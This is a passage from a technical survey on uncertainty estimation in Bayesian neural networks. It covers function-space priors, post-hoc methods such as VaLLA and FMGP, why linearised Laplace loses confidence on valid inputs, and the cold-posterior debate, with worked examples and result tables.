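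Cinquin and colleagues based the covariance on 25,000 artificial points spread evenly over the input space, so the KMNIST images served only to push the network's logits towards zero during training. Function-space empirical Bayes does much the same without any posterior variance, and it also detected unfamiliar images almost perfectly. Rudner and colleagues measured the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a random valid one. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, this probability rose from 94.9% with MAP training to 99.9% with KMNIST context points.

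For Fashion-MNIST, the choice of KMNIST seems to give the networks a strong hint about the test data, because they learn to be uncertain about handwritten characters and are then tested on handwritten digits. In the paper on function-space empirical Bayes, the results table also gives MNIST as the unfamiliar test set, but the text gives KMNIST. If the text is right, the test used the same dataset that had taught the network to be uncertain.

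The context points don't have to resemble the test images closely. Using KMNIST for context points also raised FSP-Laplace's OOD accuracy on MNIST from 0.895 to 0.977, even though the unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing. Function-space empirical Bayes, trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs from CIFAR-100 as context points, separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers 99.4% of the time, up from 93.0% with MAP training. But the choice of context points isn't enough on its own. In Cinquin and Bamler's experiment, the tractable method's OOD accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was slightly lower with KMNIST than with random points.

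Cinquin and colleagues argue that context points should cover the inputs a model might plausibly meet in use, and that their method makes no assumption about whether those inputs are familiar. This is reasonable when the developer knows what to expect. A hospital, for instance, may have many unlabelled scans from other machines and can legitimately use them as prior knowledge. But an OOD accuracy of 0.994 then measures performance on the kind of unfamiliar input the developer anticipated. To estimate performance on inputs the developer did not anticipate, a benchmark would have to fix the context points first and then test on several datasets that differ from them in different ways.

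Informative context points can also worsen calibration on valid inputs. With the regularised divergence, switching from random context points to KMNIST raised the ECE on Fashion-MNIST from 0.020 to 0.042, while accuracy stayed at about 0.91. FSP-Laplace showed no such increase.

### Later methods and applications

Some recent work avoids the infinite divergence by putting the prior back on the weights. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* constructs weight priors under which the network approximately follows a chosen Gaussian process. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2024) does this by learning the activation functions as well as the weight prior, and reports that a single wide hidden layer is then enough to match the target process closely. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the prior in function space and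 bases it on simulations. FSP-Laplace is now available in *laplax*, the library by Weber and colleagues.

Lee, Koo and Kim (2026), in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, apply the idea to predicting ships' paths. A neural ODE is a network that outputs the rate of change of a state, such as a ship's position and speed, and a numerical solver turns these rates into a path. Lee and colleagues put a Gaussian process prior on the rates of change because a prior on the paths, though the most natural choice, has no closed form after passing through the solver. They keep the usual KL divergence between weight distributions and add the same kind of quadratic penalty as FSP-Laplace at a fixed set of context points, so the objective stays finite. This is weaker than a prior on paths, because two networks that agree at the context points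 can still predict different routes.

The method was tested on ship movements in the harbour of New York and New Jersey in the first week of January 2024. For each of 40 test trajectories, a network was trained on 10 to 20 minutes of movement and then predicted the next 10 minutes.

| Prior | Average position error (km) | Final position error (km) | NLL | CRPS (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 3.03 | 4.47 | 18.90 | 1.51 |
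| With function prior, typical states | 2.80 | 3.97 | 19.31 | 1.46 |
| With function prior, states near manoeuvres | 2.66 | 3.82 | 18.96 | 1.41 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is lower for forecasts that are both narrow and close to the truth. The function prior reduced the CRPS and both position errors, most of all when the context points were concentrated where ships turn or slow down. Lee and colleagues conclude that the function prior improves calibration. The CRPS supports this, but the NLL was no better than with the weight prior alone. Errors varied a lot between trajectories, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.0 km in the average position error, so 40 trajectories are too few to firmly establish gains of this size.

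## Adding a function-space variance to a network that is already trained

FSP-Laplace changes how a network is trained, so it doesn't help someone who already has a good network and can't retrain it. The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and fit only a variance for the logits.

Linearised Laplace has a Gaussian process form that builds on *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (Khan, Immer and colleagues, 2019). Its variance depends on the training inputs and the network's predicted probabilities at those inputs, but not on the labels, so one can keep the trained network's output as the mean and look for a less demanding way to compute the variance. The exact calculation is too large for most datasets. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the kernel matrix has 500,000 rows and takes up a terabyte at four bytes per entry.

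### A few points in place of the training set

The variational linearised Laplace approximation, or VaLLA, comes from Ortega, Rodriguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato, in *Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*. It replaces the training inputs with a small set $Z$ of artificial inputs, called inducing points, usually 100 or 200 of them:

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,Z)\big[k(Z,Z)+A^{-1}\big]^{-1}k(Z,x)$$

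Here $k$ is the Jacobian kernel, and the matrix $A$ sets how much information the inducing points carry. VaLLA learns both $Z$ and $A$.

One inducing point can replace many training points. Suppose 100 training points have $p = 0.5$ and the same Jacobian as the test input, and $k = 4$ for every pair. The exact variance is $4 - 16/(4+0.04) \approx 0.04$. A single inducing point at the same place with $A = 25$ gives the same variance. An input unrelated to all the inducing points keeps its full prior variance, so too few points generally leave too much uncertainty. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, a thesis chapter on VaLLA and its successor, reports this effect on a one-dimensional problem. With the prior held fixed, VaLLA's variance started above that of linearised Laplace and approached it as the number of inducing points rose from 5 to 20.

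An ordinary sparse Gaussian process uses the same inducing points for its mean and variance, so the two cannot be changed independently. VaLLA gives the mean a separate set of points and assumes that some such set would reproduce the network's output. It can then use that output as the mean without finding the points. The assumption requires the Jacobian kernel to be flexible enough to represent the network's function, which has not been proven in general.

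### An objective that keeps some variance

The usual variational objective, the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence, fails when the mean is fixed. In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, a training point with residual $r$ contributes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{v}{2\sigma^2}$$

The residual is fixed, so the best choice of $v$ is zero. Shrinking the prior variance to zero makes $v$ zero and also removes the part of the divergence that depends on the variance. The full divergence would prevent this collapse because it also contains half the squared norm of the network's function under the kernel, which grows without limit as the prior variance shrinks. But the norm is hard to compute for a network, and VaLLA treats it as a constant.

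VaLLA instead takes the logarithm after averaging the likelihood, which is a form of $\alpha$-divergence with $\alpha = 1$. The contribution becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(2\pi(\sigma^2+v)\big) - \frac{r^2}{2(\sigma^2+v)}$$

This is largest when $\sigma^2 + v = r^2$. A residual of 2 with $\sigma^2 = 1$ therefore favours a variance of 3.

The new objective also has a weakness, because a trained network fits its training data closely and the residuals there are too small. In a two-class problem where the network gets every training label right, added variance can only lower the probability of the true label, so the data term again pushes the variance towards zero. VaLLA therefore checks the NLL on validation data every 100 steps and stops training when it rises. For CIFAR-10, the validation set consisted of random crops of 5,000 training images. Early stopping also limits under-confidence,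 since needlessly low confidence on valid inputs raises the validation NLL.

### How VaLLA compares with other Laplace variants

The table below gives results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-56, a residual network with 0.86 million weights. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Deng, Zhou and Zhu, 2022) introduces ELLA, which approximates the curvature using 2,000 random training images. The sampling-based method draws functions from the linearised posterior by optimisation, and a single draw can take as much computation as training the network.

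| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.944 | 0.252 | 0.037 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.929 | 0.843 | 0.480 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 0.898 | 1.174 | 0.579 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.944 | 0.213 | 0.022 |
| Gaussian process on 500 training images | 0.944 | 0.403 | 0.221 |
| Sampling-based linearised Laplace | 0.944 | 0.185 | 0.015 |
| ELLA | 0.944 | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| VaLLA | 0.944 | 0.183 | 0.009 |

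VaLLA narrowly had the best NLL, and its ECE was about a quarter of the MAP network's. The Kronecker-factored version was wrong on 10.2% of the images, so at least 0.477 of its ECE must come from under-confidence. The Gaussian process fitted to 500 images was also under-confident, because using so little of the training data leaves much of the prior variance in place.

VaLLA was also tested on small fully connected networks trained on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with the other dataset as the unfamiliar data. The OOD score here is the AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a random valid one.

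| Method | MNIST NLL | MNIST ECE | MNIST AUC | Fashion-MNIST NLL | Fashion-MNIST ECE | Fashion-MNIST AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.905 | 0.373 | 0.009 | 0.874 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.143 | 0.072 | 0.922 | 0.397 | 0.043 | 0.914 |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 0.094 | 0.029 | 0.949 | 0.377 | 0.014 | 0.932 |
| VaLLA, 200 points | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.921 | 0.332 | 0.013 | 0.933 |

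On MNIST, the Kronecker-factored version detected unfamiliar images better than VaLLA but had nearly three times the ECE. On Fashion-MNIST, VaLLA detected unfamiliar images just as well as the Kronecker-factored version and had a much better NLL.

VaLLA again had the best NLL on three large regression tasks, but coverage plots showed that the methods' intervals were generally too wide, which is the regression form of under-confidence.

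Each VaLLA training step inverts a matrix whose size depends on the number of inducing points, not on the size of the dataset. In a taxi-fare task with three million trips, one run stopped after using 16.6% of the training data. The Jacobians take the most computation, because VaLLA needs them and their gradients for every example in a batch and every inducing point. This made it the slowest method to train on CIFAR-10 and ruled it out for ImageNet.

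### A free choice of kernel

The fixed-mean Gaussian process (FMGP) uses no Jacobians. *Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ortega, Rodriguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) starts from a universal kernel, such as the squared-exponential kernel. Weighted sums of a universal kernel can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. Some Gaussian process with that kernel therefore has a mean arbitrarily close to the network's output, so the assumption behind VaLLA can be proved for these kernels.

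FMGP uses the same variance formula and $\alpha = 1$ objective as VaLLA. Ortega and colleagues also tested other values of $\alpha$ on a dataset for predicting songs' release years. At $\alpha = 0$, the kernel's amplitude fell to zero, as expected from the argument above, and the NLL was 3.651, compared with 3.509 at $\alpha = 1$. The root-mean-square error was 9.3168 in every case because the mean was fixed. At $\alpha = 1$, the estimated label noise fell to zero, so the kernel's variance accounted for noisy labels as well as missing data. A large variance from FMGP therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an input is unfamiliar.

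For images, the kernel multiplies a learned matrix of correlations between classes, a squared-exponential kernel on the pixels, and the similarity of the network's second-to-last-layer features. FMGP thus needs those features as well as the logits, but no derivatives. It could run on ImageNet, where even last-layer Laplace ran out of memory:

| Network | Method | NLL | ECE | Training time (hours) | Test time (minutes) |
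|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MAP | 1.247 | 0.026 | – | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | ELLA | 1.248 | 0.025 | 2.2 | 13 |
| ResNet-18 | FMGP | 1.248 | 0.015 | 5.1 | 12 |
| ResNet-152 | MAP | 0.876 | 0.050 | – | 11 |
| ResNet-152 | ELLA | 0.877 | 0.048 | 18.9 | 65 |
| ResNet-152 | FMGP | 0.865 | 0.024 | 8.3 | 21 |

FMGP roughly halved the ECE of both MAP networks but barely changed their NLL. ELLA had almost no effect on either measure. FMGP was faster only on the larger network, where Jacobians take longer to compute.

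On CIFAR-10, FMGP was among the best methods for NLL, and at the highest level of image corruption it cut the NLL from 2.65 to 1.78. But it was worse than VaLLA and ELLA at separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, which Ortega and colleagues attribute to the kernel. This may be because the prior variance under this kernel grows with the squared length of the feature vector. An unfamiliar image that barely activates the features would then get little variance, however far it is from the training data.

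Other recent methods also avoid derivatives of the whole network. For example, GAPA (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) attaches the Gaussian process to the network's activations, using stored activations from the training data, and computes uncertainty in a single pass.

### Teaching a second network the Jacobian kernel

Ortega, Rodríguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Scalable Linearized Laplace Approximation via Surrogate Neural Kernel*, return to the Jacobian kernel but never compute a full Jacobian. They train a second network $g_\phi$, the surrogate, whose outputs have the same inner products as the Jacobians. Its training targets come from Jacobian-vector products. The product $J(x)u$ is the rate at which the logits change as the weights move in direction $u$, and software can compute it without storing $J(x)$. If every entry of $u$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, then

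$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[J(x)u\,(J(x')u)^\top\big] = J(x)J(x')^\top$$

For example, take Jacobians $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$, whose inner product is 5. With $u=(1,1)$ the two products are 3 and 4, which multiply to 12. With $u=(1,-1)$ they are 1 and −2, which multiply to −2. The average is 5, and the two remaining choices of $u$ repeat these values. The surrogate minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g_\phi(x)g_\phi(x')^\top - J(x)u\,(J(x')u)^\top\big\rVert^2$$

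Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so the random noise in the targets averages out over training. The training batches also include context points so that the surrogate learns the kernel beyond the training data.

In the experiment, the surrogate had the same architecture as the original network but 100 outputs per class. It reduces computation by replacing one derivative per weight with 100 numbers, which shrinks the posterior covariance to a 100-by-100 matrix. Each prediction requires running both networks. The paper doesn't measure how closely the learned kernel matches the true one, and full linearised Laplace required too much computation to run as a check.

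### Making the kernel wrong on purpose

Ortega and colleagues also tried a deliberately biased kernel. They set the target covariance between every training image and every context point to zero and left the other targets unchanged. If $k(x,X) = 0$, the variance formula reduces to $k(x,x)$, because the training data remove nothing from the variance at $x$. In the earlier example with 100 training points, the variance would rise from 0.04 to 4.

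They tested this on a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST digits as context points and the Japanese characters of KMNIST as unfamiliar images. The table gives two AUCs, one for ranking images by the entropy of the class probabilities and one for ranking them by the entropy of the Gaussian over the logits, which depends only on the covariance. SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process and retrains the network.

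| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUC, class probabilities | AUC, logit Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.9101 | 0.2539 | 0.010 | 0.773 | – |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.9092 | 0.2714 | 0.023 | 0.841 | 0.992 |
| VaLLA | 0.9098 | 0.2516 | 0.005 | 0.677 | 0.939 |
| FMGP | 0.9100 | 0.2623 | 0.036 | 0.890 | 0.866 |
| SNGP | 0.9036 | 0.2674 | 0.011 | 0.927 | – |
| Surrogate kernel | 0.9103 | 0.2528 | 0.008 | 0.789 | 0.784 |
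| Surrogate kernel, biased | 0.9099 | 0.2530 | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.982 |

The bias raised the AUC based on the logit Gaussian from 0.784 to 0.982 and hardly changed calibration on valid images, where the ECE stayed at 0.008 and the NLL rose by 0.0002. Sampling noise alone can produce an ECE of roughly 0.007 on 10,000 test images, so small differences in ECE mean little here. Last-layer Laplace scored slightly higher on the same AUC without any context points, but its ECE was 0.023, so the advantage of the biased kernel is that it detects well without losing calibration.

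Valid images did not become under-confident because the bias does not change the covariances among training images. They might if they resembled the context points. Suppose a valid image has a logit of 3 and a prior variance of 4, and the surrogate puts half of that variance in directions reserved for context points. The training data can't remove that half, so the image keeps a variance of at least 2 and its confidence falls from 0.95 to about 0.90. Digits look nothing like clothing, so the experiment was an easy case. A hospital that used scans from another machine as context points would run a greater risk of under-confidence on valid scans.

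The improvement in the class probabilities was much smaller, from 0.789 to 0.821, and SNGP and FMGP both did better. FSP-Laplace uses context points to pull the logits towards zero, but adding a variance to a trained network leaves them unchanged. If the network gives an unfamiliar image a two-class logit of 10, a variance of 4 only lowers the confidence from 0.99995 to 0.998. The variance can therefore reveal that an image is unfamiliar even when the predicted probability is still close to 1. Someone who only wants to flag such images could use the variance as a separate score and keep the MAP probabilities.

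As with FSP-Laplace, the context points gave some information about the test data, because MNIST and KMNIST both contain handwritten characters. Ortega and colleagues note that the context points must represent the unfamiliar data for the bias to work well, and that such data are usually unavailable in advance.

### What a fixed mean protects

With the mean fixed, adding variance doesn't change the prediction in regression, but in two-class problems it can change the confidence, though not the predicted class. Like the probit formula, the exact average keeps the MAP network's class, because the Gaussian is symmetric around its mean and the sigmoid is symmetric around one half.

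With more than two classes, even the predicted class can change. Suppose five classes have MAP probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and the second logit has a variance of 16 while the others have zero variance. The second class's average probability rises to about 0.40 and the first's falls to 0.24, so the prediction changes and the confidence increases. This can't happen if the errors in the logits are independent and have equal variances.

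The extended probit, which VaLLA and FMGP use for classification, can also wrongly change the predicted class. Suppose two softmax logits are 3 and 2, and only the higher one is uncertain, with variance 16. The exact average gives the higher-logit class a probability of about 0.59, but the formula shrinks 3 to 1.11 and leaves 2 unchanged, which gives 0.29. Subtracting 3 from both logits does not change the MAP prediction, but the formula then gives 0.73, which is the MAP probability.

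Changes in the predicted class show up in the measured accuracies. Kronecker-factored Laplace lost 4.6 percentage points on the ResNet-56, although sampling noise may explain part of the loss because the table averages 64 draws. VaLLA raised the small network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 86.6% to 87.6%. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* attributes VaLLA's smaller gain on MNIST to the extended probit.

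Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. Ortega and colleagues added FMGP to CLIP, a network that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions:

| Data | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 0.887 | 0.351 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP with FMGP | 0.891 | 0.339 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 0.617 | 1.426 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP with FMGP | 0.634 | 1.375 | 0.107 |

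They read the lower NLL as a sign of better calibration, but the ECE more than tripled on both datasets. The lower NLL more likely comes from the higher accuracy. FMGP fits its variances to labels, so it can learn which of CLIP's logits to shrink. The increase in ECE is probably due to under-confidence, since CLIP was already well calibrated and added variance usually lowers confidence.

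## Why confidence also falls on valid inputs

The probit formula divides the logit by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ at every input, familiar or not, where $v$ is the logit's variance. In a two-class network with a MAP confidence of 0.95, a variance of 1 divides the logit by 1.18 and lowers the confidence to 0.92. A variance of 4 divides the logit by 1.60 and lowers the confidence to 0.86.

Lowering the confidence may correct over-confidence. If the network is right only 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.95, a variance of about 2 lowers the confidence to 0.90. A larger variance makes the network under-confident, and if the MAP network was already calibrated, any positive variance does. Valid inputs therefore avoid under-confidence only if their variance is close to zero, but it is often larger.

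### Confident training points add almost no curvature

Training points reduce the variance by adding curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so a point hardly reduces it once the predicted probability $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose a training point has $p = 0.999$ and a Jacobian of length 1, the prior precision is 0.01, and no other training point constrains the same direction in weight space. The logit variance at the point is then

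$$v = \frac{1}{0.01 + 0.000999} = 90.9$$

The posterior variance is 91% of the prior variance of 100, so the training label has barely reduced it. The logit shrinks from 6.9 to 1.14, and the confidence falls from 0.999 to 0.76, even though the input was in the training set. If 100 training points share the direction, their curvatures add up to 0.0999, the variance is 9.1 and the confidence is 0.96.

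The table repeats the calculation for other MAP probabilities.

| MAP probability | One point in the direction | 100 points in the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.9999 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

With 100 data points, raising the MAP network's confidence eventually lowers the confidence of linearised Laplace. As the MAP probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the logit doubles, but the curvature falls by a factor of 100.

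*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) explains that the method computes the curvature at the trained network's own predictions, because recomputing it for every new prior precision would take a lot of compute. If the trained network is over-confident on its training data, the curvature comes out too small and the variance too large.

### The effective number of parameters

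Individual training points can have a small variance, but there is a limit to how small it can be on average. For a single logit, multiply the variance at each training point by that point's curvature and add up the results. Since $v(x_n) = J(x_n)SJ(x_n)^\top$, the sum is the trace of $GS$:

$$\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,v(x_n) = \text{tr}(GS) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

Each term on the right is close to 1 if the data determine that direction and close to 0 if the prior does. The terms sum to the effective number of parameters, which for eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0 is 1.49 when $\alpha = 1$ and 1.99 when $\alpha = 0.01$. At fixed curvature, a wider prior always raises this number. A flexible network also has more directions that can contribute, so with a wide prior it is uncertain even where it has data.

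If 1,000 training points all have a MAP probability of 0.95, each has a curvature of 0.0475, and the total curvature is 47.5. With 50 effective parameters, the average variance is $50/47.5 = 1.05$, and a point with that variance has a confidence of 0.92. With 200 effective parameters, the average variance is 4.2 and the confidence is 0.86.

New inputs of the same kind get slightly lower confidence than training points because they did not contribute to the curvature. Leaving a training point out of the curvature raises its variance from $v$ to $v/(1-p(1-p)v)$. Here, the variance rises from 4.2 to 5.3 and the confidence falls to 0.84.

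The sum that gives the effective number of parameters puts most weight on points the network is unsure of. A lone point with $p = 0.999$ and a variance of 90.9 adds only 0.09 to it, so a small total doesn't rule out large variances at confident points.

### Test points that the kernel treats as distant

With a function-space prior, the length scale decides whether an ordinary test point counts as close to the training data. For a squared-exponential kernel and one training input at distance $d$, where the function's value is known without noise, the share of the prior variance that remains is

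$$1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

At a distance of 0.5, this is 22% for a length scale of 1 and 98% for a length scale of 0.25. The table shows the effect on a logit of 4 (MAP confidence 0.98) with a prior variance of 25, first with one training input and then with a second at the same distance on the other side.

| Length scale | Variance left, one neighbour | Confidence | Variance left, two neighbours | Confidence |
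|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.90 | 3% | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% | 0.78 |

More data help a lot with the long length scale and hardly at all with the short one. The calculation keeps the logit at 4, as a method with a fixed mean would. If the mean also comes from the Gaussian process, then under the short length scale the logit falls from 4 at the one neighbour to 0.54 at the test point, where the confidence is also only 0.54.

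A length scale that suits one input dimension can be far too short for many. If 784 pixels vary independently with variance 1, two random images are typically about 40 units apart, and with a length scale of 1 the function values at those images have practically zero correlation. Real pixels are not independent, but the length scale still has to match the distance between neighbouring images.

### How much the Gaussian shape adds

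The prior and the data might justify low confidence on valid inputs, or the approximation might cause it. We can check this in a model with one weight. Suppose the logit is $f(x) = w$ at every input, all $N$ training labels are the first class, and the prior precision is 0.01 for both training and the Laplace approximation. The model is already linear in its weight, so linearising it changes nothing, and the approximation differs from the exact posterior only in being Gaussian.

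| Training points | MAP probability | Laplace variance | Linearised Laplace | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.966 | 23.6 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.9993 | 12.1 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.99999 | 8.1 | 0.996 | 0.99998 |

The exact posterior is less confident than the MAP estimate, and linearised Laplace is much less confident than either because its Gaussian cannot capture the posterior's skew. One label of the first class is compatible with a weight of 3, 10 or 20, but hardly with a weight of −5. The Gaussian is symmetric around the MAP estimate, so it extends equally far in both directions. With one training point, it puts 24% of its probability on negative weights, which predict the wrong class, while the exact posterior puts about 6% there.

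### Ignoring the correlations between weights

Diagonal approximations add a further error. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, study Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is available. They prove that mean-field inference underestimates the variance of the weights, in line with its reputation for underestimating uncertainty, but that its predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact one. Their analysis uses the correct prior and noise level, so neither can cause the overestimate.

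Their result carries over to linearised Laplace because the best Gaussian with independent weights in this setting gives each weight a variance of one over the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix. A diagonal Laplace approximation uses the same formula. Its effective number of parameters is

$$\sum_i \frac{G_{ii}}{G_{ii}+\alpha}$$

The diagonal entries of $G$ have the same sum as its eigenvalues but are more evenly spread, and $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ flattens as $\lambda$ grows. The diagonal version therefore has at least as many effective parameters as the full version, and usually more.

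The error can be very large in a model with many weights. The earlier example, in which the data constrain only the sum of two weights, can be extended to $P$ weights, again with an eigenvalue of 100 and $\alpha = 1$. For a familiar input with a Jacobian of length 1, the full posterior gives a variance of 0.0099 whatever $P$ is. The diagonal version gives $P/(P+100)$, which is 0.02 for two weights and 0.91 for 1,024, close to the prior variance of 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that in a setup like this, the predictive variance tends to the prior variance as the number of weights grows. In their simulation with 1,024 weights, mean-field inference predicted familiar inputs far worse than the MAP estimate did.

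One remedy is to multiply the whole covariance by a temperature $T$ below 1, which gives a cold posterior. In the example with 1,024 weights, $T = 0.011$ brings the variance on familiar inputs back to 0.0099. But it also reduces the variance from 0.91 to 0.0099 in directions that the data don't constrain, where the correct value is 1. Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict on real regression data, with models of 500 fixed basis functions. The temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 on ordinary test points and higher, often above 1, on out-of-distribution points.

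The evidence for neural networks is only preliminary. When fitted to a one-dimensional sine wave with mean-field inference, a network with 512-unit layers had much wider error bars at the data than one with 16-unit layers.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares seven approximate methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The choice of method affected the results much more than the shape of the prior did. Linearised Laplace with a diagonal GGN had a good NLL but a considerably worse ECE, and its response to cooling varied. This fits the account of diagonal approximations, though the ECE does not show whether the models were under-confident. Cheng and colleagues also chose the training settings by validation accuracy, which may have worsened some methods' calibration.

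### Whether the prior is to blame

Cheng and colleagues tried Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors and found little difference between them. But they held each prior's settings fixed, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the prior's width, which the arithmetic above shows is decisive. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) notes that there is no way to choose the prior precision in advance.

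A prior with the same precision for every weight also has a flaw that changing the prior's width does not fix. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by 3 and dividing the weights out of it by 3 leaves the function unchanged but changes the prior variance of the outputs. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* analyses this effect for the regression model $f(x) = c\,\text{ReLU}(ax)$, using the precision that maximises the marginal likelihood (the probability of the training data averaged over the prior).

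With $a = c = 1$ and training inputs whose squares sum to 100 times the noise variance, the formula in that paper gives a precision of 0.50. With $a = 3$ and $c = 1/3$, which is the same function, it gives 0.11. The prior variance of the output at $x = 1$ rises from 4 to 83, but the posterior variance at any input $x$ is about $0.01x^2$ in both cases, because the data fully determine the one parameter direction that affects the output. In a larger network, the outputs at valid inputs also depend on directions that the data determine only weakly, so the difference in precision would change the posterior variance at those inputs.

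The paper proposes rescaling every hidden unit to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the approximation, so that all versions of one function get the same uncertainty. Training with weight decay already pushes towards this balance, since $a^2 + c^2$ is smallest for a given function when $a = c$. The problem should therefore be worst for networks trained with little weight decay or stopped early.

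### The label noise that the softmax assumes

In regression, the noise variance represents how reliable the labels are, but softmax classification has no such parameter. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) argues that, as a result, the standard likelihood overstates the noise in curated datasets such as CIFAR-10, where almost every label is correct.

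They look at one training input in isolation and start from a uniform distribution over its class probabilities. After one observed label, the average probability of that label is

$$\frac{2}{C+1}$$

This is 0.67 for two classes, 0.18 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. Someone who knows the labels are clean should be far more certain than that about a training example.

As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, a network's prior is not uniform over the class probabilities, so the formula doesn't predict what a real network will do. A wide Gaussian prior on the logit already favours probabilities near 0 and 1, which is why the exact posterior in the one-weight model gave 0.92 after a single label rather than 0.67.

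They also report an argument by Laurence Aitchison about how datasets are made. Suppose five people label every image and the dataset keeps only the images on which all five agree. If each labeller picks the first of two classes with probability 0.9, all five pick it 59% of the time and the other class 0.001% of the time. A label that passes this filter is almost certain, even though each labeller's choice was noisy.

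One correction, called tempering the likelihood, counts each label $1/T$ times. The average probability becomes $(1+1/T)/(C+1/T)$, or 0.505 for a hundred classes and $T = 0.01$. Another is the noisy Dirichlet model, which keeps the softmax likelihood and adds a prior that makes the network confident in some class at each training input, without specifying which. It can also give 0.505. This prior applies only at the training inputs, so it doesn't favour high confidence elsewhere.

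For linearised Laplace, tempering the likelihood differs greatly from cooling the whole posterior. Tempering divides only $G$ by $T$, while cooling multiplies the whole covariance by $T$. The table compares the single training point from earlier, with $p = 0.999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, to an unfamiliar input that has the same logit but depends on a direction the data do not constrain. The trained weights stay fixed and $T$ is 0.01.

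| Version | Lone training point | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Tempered likelihood | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Cold posterior | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The standard version gives nearly the same confidence on the training point and the unfamiliar input. Tempering the likelihood restores confidence on the training point and leaves the model uncertain about the unfamiliar input, while cooling removes nearly all the added uncertainty from both. Odgers and colleagues recommend tempering when the likelihood or the prior is wrong. They prefer cooling when the approximation is poor, because cooling leaves the mean unchanged in their linear model.

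Data augmentation can increase the assumed noise. Training code often shows the network a randomly flipped or cropped version of each image. If there are $K$ versions, each one counts as $1/K$ of an observation on average. Kapoor and colleagues demonstrate the effect using a Gaussian process whose kernel is exactly zero beyond the length scale, with the augmented points placed much further than that from the original. The copies then give no information about the original, whose own label has lost most of its weight, so the fit becomes less confident as $K$ grows. In a real network, the predictions for a photograph and its mirror image are closely related, so the loss of confidence should be smaller.

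In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the ordinary softmax likelihood needed a temperature of about $10^{-3}$ for the best accuracy, while the noisy Dirichlet model was close to its best at a temperature of 1. Changing the likelihood or prior can therefore replace lowering the temperature, although accuracy is only indirect evidence about confidence.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

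The wider debate began in 2020, when Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that Bayesian neural networks predicted better at temperatures below 1. At a temperature of 1, they could do worse than networks trained the ordinary way. A temperature of 1 should be best if the model is correct and inference is exact, so something in the usual setup had to be wrong.

Wenzel's group suspected that cooling helped because of the Gaussian prior. Kapoor and colleagues point to later work by Pavel Izmailov and others, who used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found no benefit from cooling in any of the original examples once they removed data augmentation. But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because cooling still helped when Seth Nabarro and colleagues built augmentation into the likelihood properly. Odgers and colleagues get the same effect from mean-field inference with a correct model and no augmentation,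 and Cheng and colleagues observed it in several methods without augmentation.

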